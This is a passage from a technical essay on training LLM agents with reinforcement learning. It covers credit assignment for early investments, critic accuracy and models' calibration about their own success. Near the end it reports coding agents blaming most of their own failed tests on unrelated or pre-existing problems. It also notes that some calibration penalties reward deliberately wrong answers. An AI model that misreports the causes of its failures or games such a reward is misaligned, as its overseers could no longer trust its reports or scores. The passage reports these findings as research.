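Suppose the agent in Case A spends three steps on its script, then makes a fatal error ten steps later. GRPO gives the whole episode one score, so it penalises the script as heavily as the error. In another episode, the agent skips the script, happens to succeed, and gets full credit for skipping. Over enough episodes, this misplaced credit and blame averages out, and training favours the script because the agent succeeds more often with it.

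A standard sample-size formula shows how many episodes "enough" might be. If the two options succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes needed for each option is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance (the chance of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting the real one). At q = 0.95, the success probabilities are 0.463 and 0.358, so n is about 340. At q = 0.99, they are 0.860 and 0.818, so n is about 1,200. The more reliable agent needs more episodes because the script raises its success probability by less.

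The calculation assumes independent attempts at a single task, a constant q, and an agent that chooses both options equally often. If the agent wrote the script in only 10% of episodes, the total number of episodes needed at q = 0.95 would rise from about 680 to about 1,960. Real training mixes tasks, and each update changes the policy.

Training doesn't require statistically significant results, because errors in different updates can cancel out. But the result from a single group is unreliable. In a group of eight with four attempts of each kind at q = 0.95, the script has more successes 48% of the time, fewer 25% of the time, and the same number otherwise. At q = 0.99, it has more successes only 36% of the time.

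A whole update is more informative. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 128 episodes in each of 150 updates. If those were all attempts at Case A, split evenly between the script and the alternative, the script would have the lower success rate in about 10% of updates at q = 0.95 and 22% at q = 0.99. Over 150 updates, such errors should largely average out for a choice that comes up in every episode. For an investment that helps on only a few tasks, far fewer episodes would show the benefit.

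Choices the model makes almost every time also change slowly, as the gradient for Case A showed. In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that the expected squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores for its options shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its choice.

Longer episodes can make gradient estimates noisier. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the variance of GRPO's gradient estimates relative to the squared size of the average gradient. When they lengthened episodes from 5 to 200 actions, this ratio rose from 13 to 533 in a simple control task and from 144 to 4,032 in a more complex one. They measured the whole gradient, not the part that comes from early actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, cautions that no universal rule links noise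 to episode length, because noise also depends on the baseline and the mix of episodes.

### Credit from a critic's predictions

A critic can reduce the noise by making predictions before and after an action, so that credit doesn't depend entirely on the final reward. PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a critic, usually combines these predictions using *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) sets out the calculation for an outcome reward.

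Let V(s_t) be the critic's prediction at step t, and let r_t be the reward, which is zero until the end. With γ = 1, the algorithm computes a *residual* for each step, which is the change in the prediction plus any reward:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

If the prediction rises from 0.37 to 0.46 when the agent decides to write the script, the residual is +0.09. At the last step there is no further prediction, so the residual is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction. The advantage estimate adds up the residuals from the action onwards, shrinking the weight by a factor λ (lambda) at each step:

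Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the prediction at the time of the action. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy because it includes the effects of chance throughout the rest of the episode. At λ = 0, only δ_t remains, so the credit depends on just two neighbouring predictions. Values in between give less noisy estimates than λ = 1 but rely more on the critic.

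Many developers set λ to 0.95. *VAPO* (2025), which describes a critic-based training method from ByteDance, points out that 0.95^100 is about 0.006. The residual that contains the final reward therefore has almost no weight for an action 100 tokens before the end. Nearly all the credit comes from the critic's predictions, and half the weight falls on the next 14 tokens. An agent can produce 100 tokens within a single step, so the final reward keeps much more weight if a developer applies λ once per step instead of once per token. For an action 15 steps before the end, that weight is about one half.

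λ isn't a discount for the risk of failure, although it appears beside γ in the formula. If the critic's predictions were exact, the average estimate would be correct at any λ, because the residuals after the action would average zero. A low λ biases the average only when the critic is wrong. Suppose the critic predicts 0.369 whether or not the agent has decided to write the script, and moves to the correct value only 100 tokens later. The script's true advantage is +0.094, but its average estimate is 0.006 times that, or about 0.0006. This is still positive, but so small that training gives the agent almost no push towards writing scripts.

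*VAPO* adjusts λ to the length of the response by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the length in tokens and α is a constant. The final reward's weight for the earliest token therefore stays near e^(−1/α) however long the response is. Qi and colleagues compared this rule with fixed settings on mathematics problems. With λ fixed at 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on unseen problems later declined. With λ fixed at 1, the model avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The best compromise was the adjusted rule with α = 0.4. For the earliest token, it gives the final reward a weight of about 8%, and the other 92% still depends on the critic.

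### How accurate critics are far from the outcome

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether an ordinary PPO critic can tell good actions from bad ones at different distances from the end of an episode. They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. From the same point in an episode, they sampled several next actions and, after each one, ran the episode to the end several times. They ranked the actions by average return and counted how often the critic put a pair of actions in the same order. They also measured *explained variance*, the share of the variation in actual values that the critic's predictions account for. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the same number.

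The researchers sorted the starting points into three equal groups by the number of steps remaining. In both environments, explained variance fell steadily from the group nearest the end to the group farthest from it. Ranking accuracy also fell, and in the farthest group it approached the 50% expected from guessing. During training, the rankings improved overall but unevenly, while the critic's prediction error fell at first, then rose and fluctuated. The paper plots these results without giving their values, and it doesn't state how many actions or continuations were sampled.

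A ranking of actions based on only a few continuations is unreliable. With four continuations per action in Case A, even a perfect critic would agree with the reference ranking in only 66% of untied comparisons at q = 0.95, and 60% at q = 0.99. The reference is probably also less reliable far from the end of the episode, because more chance events come between an action and the outcome. Some of the fall in agreement towards 50% may therefore come from the test rather than the critic.

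### Predicting success explicitly

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose SCALE, which gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability of eventual success. At every point in an episode, training compares this prediction with the episode's final outcome. SCALE then applies the GAE formula to changes in the predicted probability and adds the result to the ordinary advantage.

SCALE gives the added credit a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how reliable the success predictions are. The weight is the product of the predictions' explained variance and their improvement in squared error over always predicting the average success rate. If either is zero or negative, SCALE uses only the ordinary advantage. But it computes one weight for a whole batch, so if the critic is accurate near the end of an episode and poor at the start, the added credit gets the same weight in both places.

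If the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ = 1, value equals success probability, so a value output and a success-probability output would have the same target. The targets differ when rewards are discounted, or when they are graded as in WebShop, which gives partial scores for products that match only some of the customer's requirements.

The paper also derives how accurate the success predictions need to be. If they are never off by more than ε, the average estimates rank two actions correctly whenever their success probabilities differ by more than 2ε. For Case A, this guarantee requires ε to be below about 0.052 at q = 0.95 and 0.021 at q = 0.99. With a larger error, the ranking may be wrong however many episodes the developer collects.

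SCALE raised success rates on most benchmarks. The table shows averages of three runs, including results on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

| Model and environment | PPO | Best competing method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ScienceWorld | 10.9% | 45.3% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 51.5% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
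| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 24.0% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 68.7% | 79.7% | 83.8% |

The gains over PPO are large, but those over the best competing method are only 1.5 to 4.1 percentage points. The ScienceWorld figures also need careful interpretation, because an episode that hits the step limit can count as a success if its score is above zero. The success output therefore doesn't learn the full risk of running out of steps in that environment.

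Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method. On BFCL-v4, a test of function calling, Qwen3-8B scored 51.75% with the full method and 46.25% when they didn't use the success predictions to assign credit. Without the success output, it scored 43.25%. That is still well above the 36.25% it scored with ordinary PPO, so part of the gain came from something the paper doesn't identify. When they credited each action only with the immediate change in predicted success, the model scored 39.75%, lower than with no success credit. This would make sense if single predictions are too inaccurate to rely on.

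The new critic had higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks. Liu and colleagues don't report results by distance from the end of the episode, so the improvement may not extend to the earliest decisions. A better critic also doesn't always produce a better agent. In *T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work in a command-line terminal, a higher learning rate for the critic made its explained variance first turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the agent's reward stayed flat. According to the report, when nearly every attempt at a hard task scores zero, predicting those zeros more accurately gives no information about partial progress.

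### Showing the critic other attempts

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the critic other attempts at the same problem, each labelled with its final reward. The policy doesn't receive these examples, so it works as usual after training. The examples exclude the attempt the critic is evaluating, because otherwise the critic could repeat that attempt's known reward, and every advantage would be zero.

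The critic was tested at nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 attempts at mathematics problems, with the true value at each point estimated from eight fresh continuations. A standard critic had a squared error of 0.17 in the first third of an attempt, 0.29 in the middle third and 0.05 in the last. With the examples, the errors were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. In the middle third, the standard critic did worse than it would have by predicting 0.5 everywhere, which can't produce a squared error above 0.25.

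Unlike Liu and colleagues, they found the largest errors in the middle, not at the start. The two results are compatible because explained variance depends on how much the true values vary. If values differ little at the start, a critic can have a small squared error there even if its estimates don't distinguish better situations from worse ones.

The remaining error is large for a choice like Case A, where the guarantee at q = 0.95 needed an error of about 0.05. Sampling noise from eight continuations accounts for at most about 0.03 of the squared error, which leaves a typical error above 0.2 in the first third, even with the examples. The critic may rank actions better than these figures suggest, because an error that affects both options equally cancels out in a comparison. However, the study didn't compare alternative actions from the same point.

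The more accurate predictions made a low λ usable. After training on 1,024 attempts with λ = 0, the policy solved 29.3% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 19.0% for GRPO. With a standard critic, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 reduced accuracy from 17.3% to 11.5%. The evidence comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters and a critic that stayed fixed while the policy trained.

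One advantage of the method for the failure-risk discount is that the examples show how often this policy fails at this task, provided they come from the policy's current version.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Tan and colleagues use the language model to assign credit to individual actions. After an episode succeeds, they add the outcome to the prompt and compute how probable each of the agent's actions is given that outcome. Actions that score above the episode's average get more credit, and those below it get less. They limit the adjustment to 20% either way and add the result to the ordinary GRPO score.

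On ALFWorld, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 77.6% to 91.4%. But the researchers noticed that the model sometimes gave low scores to early preparatory actions, such as going to a room or opening a container, even though success depended on them. They corrected for this by averaging each action's score with the next action's. The 7B model's success rate then rose to 96.9%, while a 1.5B model's barely changed, from 87.0% to 87.2%.

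As written, the correction moves credit back by only one step, so it wouldn't help a script whose benefit comes ten steps later. The formula also multiplies the final reward by 0.95 for each remaining step. Forty steps before the end, the reward counts for only 13% of its full value, and a 20% increase can't make up for that. The ordinary GRPO score isn't discounted this way, which limits the discount's effect on the total.

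In WebShop, the agents finished in about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to fewer redundant actions. Success rates also rose, so the agents probably dropped few actions they needed. But WebShop episodes last at most 15 steps, which leaves little room for actions whose benefits come much later.

### Branching from the same point

Researchers can also measure the value of a decision directly by returning to that point and running the agent again. *FOCUS* (2026) uses these extra runs to correct a critic, and it selects which points to run them from. This selection reduced the critic's error more efficiently than picking points at random, even when the critic's initial predictions were constant or random. The error was measured against the average outcome of 16 continuations. The critic also ranked situations more and more accurately as training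 went on. These results pool early and late decision points, so they don't show how much the critic improved on early ones.

Branching holds everything before the decision fixed, which helps a lot late in an episode but little at the start, when there is not much to hold fixed. Comparing the two options in Case A at q = 0.95 would still take about 340 continuations per option, each a nearly complete episode. Early decisions therefore take the most computation to check this way.

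### Noise or a consistent bias?

Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the two need different remedies. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO at several batch sizes. With terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points at 128 and 512 episodes per update, but the two were level at 2,048. In mathematics, once batches reached 1,024, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most heavily on its critic. These results are consistent with GRPO's errors being mostly noise, and with a critic adding bias that larger batches don't remove.

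A biased critic can discourage long responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied critics initialised from a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. These critics gave low values to the early part of a response because it was incomplete. The values rose as the response went on, and GAE credited the tokens for each rise, the earliest ones most of all. Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. Training the critic on actual outcomes beforehand, and using λ = 1 for its targets, raised the score on competition mathematics from 5.6 to 49.0.

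A low γ had a similar effect in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), where the model quickly gave up on approaches that didn't seem to lead immediately to a correct answer. However, that bias comes from the objective, so even a perfect critic would not remove it.

For early investments, the direction of the bias depends on what the critic has learned to associate with success. In Case A at q = 0.95, a critic that measures progress only by finished work would value the agent at 0.358 after three steps spent on the script and at 0.418 after three steps of ordinary work. The true values are 0.540 and 0.418, so this critic would consistently discourage the script. A critic trained on agents whose careful attempts happen to include tests could instead overvalue testing.

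The low scores that Tan and colleagues found for preparatory actions are the most direct evidence of a bias against investing, but they come from a language model's judgement in hindsight, not from a trained critic. The studies of trained critics don't establish whether critics undervalue preparation. A ranking accuracy near 50% could come from random errors, or from a critic that always ranks preparation lower in a set of cases where preparation is the better choice half the time. Squared errors don't show whether predictions were too high or too low. To find out, researchers would have to compare the estimated and actual advantages of early investments separately from those of other actions, and repeat the comparison for agents of different reliability.

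## Do trained models know their own chance of finishing?

A critic estimates the chance of success during training, but developers discard the critic afterwards. Any estimate the trained agent still has must be part of the policy. It might be in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The model might also state a probability when asked, though that figure may not affect what it does. Or the agent might have no estimate, only habits that happen to suit its success rate. For example, always submitting after the second passing test may suit an agent's reliability even if the agent doesn't represent that reliability anywhere.

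### When success pays for self-knowledge

Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing or declining it. If its chance of success is p, attempting the task earns p on average, which is never less than the 0 it gets for declining. The agent should therefore attempt every task, whether it estimates p at 5% or 95%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about answering questions. A reward for correctness alone gives a lucky guess the same score as a confident right answer, and a wrong answer the same score as no answer.

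If the penalty for failing is C, the agent should attempt the task only if its chance of finishing, p, is above C/(1 + C), which is 50% when C is 1. A mistaken estimate of p now loses reward, but only if it falls on the wrong side of this threshold.

Choices within an episode can create this pressure without any penalty for failing. Suppose half of the coding agent's projects are familiar (q = 0.999) and half are unfamiliar (q = 0.98). If it always writes the test suite, it succeeds 50.5% of the time. If it writes the suite only on familiar projects, it succeeds 54.3% of the time. Telling the two kinds of project apart therefore raises the average outcome reward by nearly four percentage points, but a more precise estimate of q doesn't raise it further. In Case A, even telling them apart doesn't raise the reward, because writing the script is the better choice at every q below 1.

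Knowing p may not be enough, because the agent also needs to know why it would fail. On an unfamiliar project, it succeeds about 25% of the time without the test suite and less often with it. On a familiar but very difficult project, the finished work is correct only 27% of the time without tests and 35% with them, and the agent succeeds overall about 26% of the time without the suite and 32% with it. Its chance of success without tests is almost the same on both projects, but it should write tests only on the second. The failure-risk discount depends on the risk per step, whereas most studies of self-knowledge measure p.

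### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before making its prediction.

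Every model overestimated its success rate. Among Claude models, this overconfidence shrank steadily as general capability rose, but the other two families showed no such trend.

Most models could still distinguish, to some extent, the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. They scored above 0.5 on the usual measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An overconfident model can still rank tasks well. For example, a model that gives 95% to every task it will solve and 85% to every task it will fail has an AUROC of 1, even though it may expect far too many successes. More capable Claude models seemed to rank tasks better, but most Claude models still did worse than several Llama and GPT models.

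### Nine contracts

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and learned the result, which stayed in its context for later decisions.

The series drew on 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each series had nine tasks, and the experiment used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

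Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Even after a run of contracts in which they could do only half the tasks, all the models predicted success more than half the time on average.

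The improvement came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models' ability to rank tasks improved only slightly or not at all. For example, the model with estimates of 95% and 85% accepts every contract and breaks even if its threshold is 50%. Raising the threshold to 90% makes it accept only the solvable ones and earn the maximum, even though its estimates haven't changed.

The lesson was easier to learn because the models were instructed that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more careful afterwards. With these tasks, a model could also do well by judging how hard a task was in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

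### Sound decisions from wrong estimates

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. They grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far. In each group, they looked for a cut-off in the estimates above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. For every model, such cut-offs matched nearly all decisions.

From the cut-offs they worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off probability p, a model with profit w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

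p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value, or utility, of a given profit. For every model, u rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent, and each extra dollar added less than the one before, which indicates risk aversion. The rise is not much of a test, though. The equation makes each extra dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the previous one, which is positive for any cut-off strictly between 0 and 1. The stronger evidence is that the models kept to a cut-off at all.

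A model that had learned to distrust its own high estimates would also appear risk-averse, because it would require an estimate above 50% before accepting. That would fit Claude Sonnet 3.5, which became much more selective while its stated probabilities fell only a little. The answer format also required the model to write its probability immediately before its decision, which may be why the two agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would consult such an estimate if nobody asked for one.

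If the finding carries over to ordinary work, a model may apply the failure-risk discount correctly but use the wrong probability. In Case C, an agent whose reliability is 0.95 but who believes its reliability is 0.99 would keep working on a draft that it should submit.

Overconfidence can also lead to too little investment. In the version of Case A where installing a package ruins the environment 10% of the time, an agent with a reliability of 0.99 should skip the script. An agent with a reliability of 0.95 that believes its reliability is 0.99 also skips it, and succeeds 36% of the time instead of the 42% it would achieve with the script. Both agents already reason correctly about risk, so better reasoning would not help them.

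### Confidence during and after the work

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. They allowed ten OpenAI and Claude models 70 tool calls per issue, a limit that rarely constrained them. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue. Most models' estimates did not improve as the work progressed, although the researchers had expected them to.

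All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' ranking of issues improved early on, as their confidence rose quickly on the issues they would resolve. Their ranking then became worse than it was at the start, as their confidence slowly rose on the other issues too. Most OpenAI models ranked issues better as they worked. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

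*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 harder issues from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the model that did the work made the predictions. This copy could read the repository but not run code. In one condition it saw only the issue and the original code, and in another it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of the review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

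| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted from the patch | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The paper's most striking result, a predicted 77% against an actual 22%, comes from Gemini reviewing finished patches, so it measures how well the model checks work, not how well it predicts failure beforehand. Predictions made before the work are more relevant to early investments. If the risk of failure were the same at each step, an agent that estimated its chance of success at 70% when it was actually 35% would be assuming about a third of the true risk per step. In a choice like Case C, it would accept about three times as many extra steps as it should.

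Seeing the patch didn't help the models tell successes from failures. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 for estimates made before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 for those made afterwards, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad patches, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration.

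The estimates also changed during the work, but in the opposite direction from the Sonnet models' estimates in Barkan and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. It fell further in runs that succeeded (by 46 percentage points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points), so an agent that gave up when its estimate fell would have abandoned many runs that went on to succeed. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They used different models and tasks, and an agent may judge its own progress differently from a copy reading the record.

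### Does a reward for correctness make models overconfident?

Developers trained many of these models with reinforcement learning but also with other methods, so the models' overconfidence may not come from reinforcement learning. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

Damani and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Training with a reward for correctness alone lowered this error from 0.53 to 0.37 on the training task but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other tasks.

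The trained model seems to have claimed 100% confidence in every answer, since doing so would produce exactly its scores. It was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. On the other tasks it was wrong 46% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.46 and again an AUROC of 0.50. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA because training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. On the other tasks accuracy hardly changed, so the increase in confidence raised calibration error.

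Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They measured confidence partly by the probability the model assigned to its own response, which rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. By this measure overconfidence grew, but overall calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose. A high response probability mainly means that the model would write nearly the same thing again. Training for correctness encourages this whether or not the model has any estimate of its chance of being right.

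When Ma and colleagues instead asked the model to state its confidence, overconfidence fell along with the error rate. But the stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532. AUROC also fell in Damani and colleagues' experiment, from 0.54 to 0.50. Whether binary rewards worsen calibration therefore depends on the measure and the task.

In both experiments, the model gave its confidence after it had answered. The experiments directly test the effect of reinforcement learning, but they don't test predictions made before a long task, which an agent would need to decide whether to invest early.

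### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence c along with its answer and used the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The model does best by stating c = p, and it then earns p², so it still gains by finding better answers.

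Some penalties for poor calibration can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. If the developers used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0.

With the squared penalty, calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other tasks, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 with the correctness reward. Accuracy was slightly lower on HotpotQA (62.1% versus 63.0%) and slightly higher on the other tasks. The reward itself improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty that it encouraged. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the model trained for calibration reached 0.09 without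 that reasoning.

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they used the same reward. On one mathematics competition, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. They show that when a model is overconfident, but more confident in its correct answers than its wrong ones, the update that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse. This is consistent with the formula above, which describes the best final policy rather than the updates that lead to it. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. Averaged over five benchmarks, this method reached an accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as GRPO, with a calibration error of 0.128.

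*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also separates the two. It measures confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that probability directly on whether the answer was correct. It reports that accuracy and calibration improved together.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses even before this kind of training. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. Between two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy differed by 39.1% but average confidence by only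 9.7%.

The cause is the same as for a script that the agent hardly ever writes. The gradient for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it, so a model that almost never says "20%" gets almost no training in when to say it. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained models by imitation to use the whole range of confidence values. If a model solved a question 30% of the time, they assigned a confidence of 65% to its correct responses and 15% to its wrong ones, so that its average confidence was 30%. This preparation improved calibration and discrimination with all five calibration methods they tested.

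The learning algorithm can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast uncertain events and rewarded them by the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. In a simple simulation, models trained with GRPO moved to forecasts of 1% or 99% whatever the true probability, with a calibration error of 0.239. Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation reduced the error to 0.002. With Qwen3-4B and data from gene experiments, the same change reduced the error from 0.292 to 0.036, and PPO did about as well.

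All forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they turn out right or wrong together. When confident forecasts turn out wrong, their scores are widely spread, and dividing by their large standard deviation shrinks the penalty. The comparison changes only this division, so it establishes that the division is the cause, but only for forecasts of outside events, not of an agent's own success. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the division can flatten or shift forecasts, depending on how the scores vary.

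### Training agents to predict their own success

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a calibration reward to whole episodes. A Qwen2.5-7B agent doing ALFWorld household tasks estimated its chance of eventually succeeding at every step. Training rewarded it for success and for how close each estimate came to the episode's outcome. A control agent earned the same reward for success and a small one for stating its confidence in the right format, but nothing for the accuracy of that confidence.

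| Agent | Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC in the first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 |
| Four versions with a calibration reward | 18.9–20.3% | 0.053–0.115 | 0.737–0.790 |

The control comes close to testing whether an outcome reward alone teaches an agent its own chance of finishing. Neither its predictions nor its success rate improved measurably. An agent that learned so little about the task might not learn much about itself either, so this is weak evidence that outcome rewards can't teach agents their chance of finishing.

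Much of the drop in calibration error came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and a model could get a low calibration error by stating the average success rate every time. The rise in AUROC shows that the agents also learned to distinguish between situations. They mainly learned to predict which tasks they would fail, and could do so by the first step. On ALFWorld, they didn't get measurably better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, but on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, they improved at this in the first few steps.

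An agent deciding whether to invest early could use a forecast for the whole task, made before it has done much work. But a low forecast could mean either that the agent is likely to make a mistake along the way or that it can't find the answer. The ALFWorld agents also succeeded no more often with better forecasts, so there is no sign that they used the forecasts to choose better actions.

### Reading success from activations

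A model could have information about its chances of success that it doesn't put into words. Researchers look for this information by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the model will succeed.

Probes can often predict well from a model's activations whether it will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this before the model starts its answer, although simple probes do worse when the model reasons at length. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, it reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a more flexible one. For agents, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two Qwen models after a single round of TextCraft, a crafting game. On an online shopping task, the AUROC of one model's probe rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third.

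*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents' activations represent the program they are working on, including its past changes and future edits. If this representation also reflects whether the code works, an agent in Case C could use it to judge whether its draft is worth submitting.

Some of the probes' success may come from recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two software issues, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and one that it solved in only one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty attempts, but 0.50, no better than chance, when it compares attempts at the same issue.

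One study ran probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 software issues ten times. Among attempts at the same issue, the average AUROC over the first ten turns was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. For the second model, the data rule out a value above about 0.55 but not a weaker signal. Predictions from the agents' visible behaviour were more accurate later in an episode and for weaker models.

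Visible signs of trouble can also make activations look more informative than they are. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector based on activations reached an AUROC of 0.787 on customer-service tasks, but 0.624 for failures with no surface sign, such as the agent handing the task to a human.

Information about task difficulty would still be useful to an agent deciding whether to invest, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model has estimated its own chance of finishing. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could identify the software repository almost perfectly from the activations, so a probe could learn from its own training data which repositories are hard. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the agent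 invests differently.

### Testing habits in newer agents

Many of these results come from small open models or from commercial models released in 2025 or earlier. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a benchmark where coding agents add features to a project in stages. The benchmark records what agents do after a failure, but not the probabilities they state.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents didn't notice the earlier errors. Nine agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code program made more tool calls after a failed stage than after a successful one, with medians 4–18% higher, but the share of calls they spent on testing barely changed. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share was about 15% in both cases.

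This may be a fixed testing habit, but the agents may also not have known that anything was wrong, because hidden tests decided whether a stage had failed. The stages in which an agent's own final test failed are better evidence, because the agent had a warning. In 321 of 367 such stages, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to a problem that already existed. Some of those explanations may have been correct, since faulty code that the agent inherited could have caused the failure.

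## Does the learned behaviour follow when reliability changes after training?

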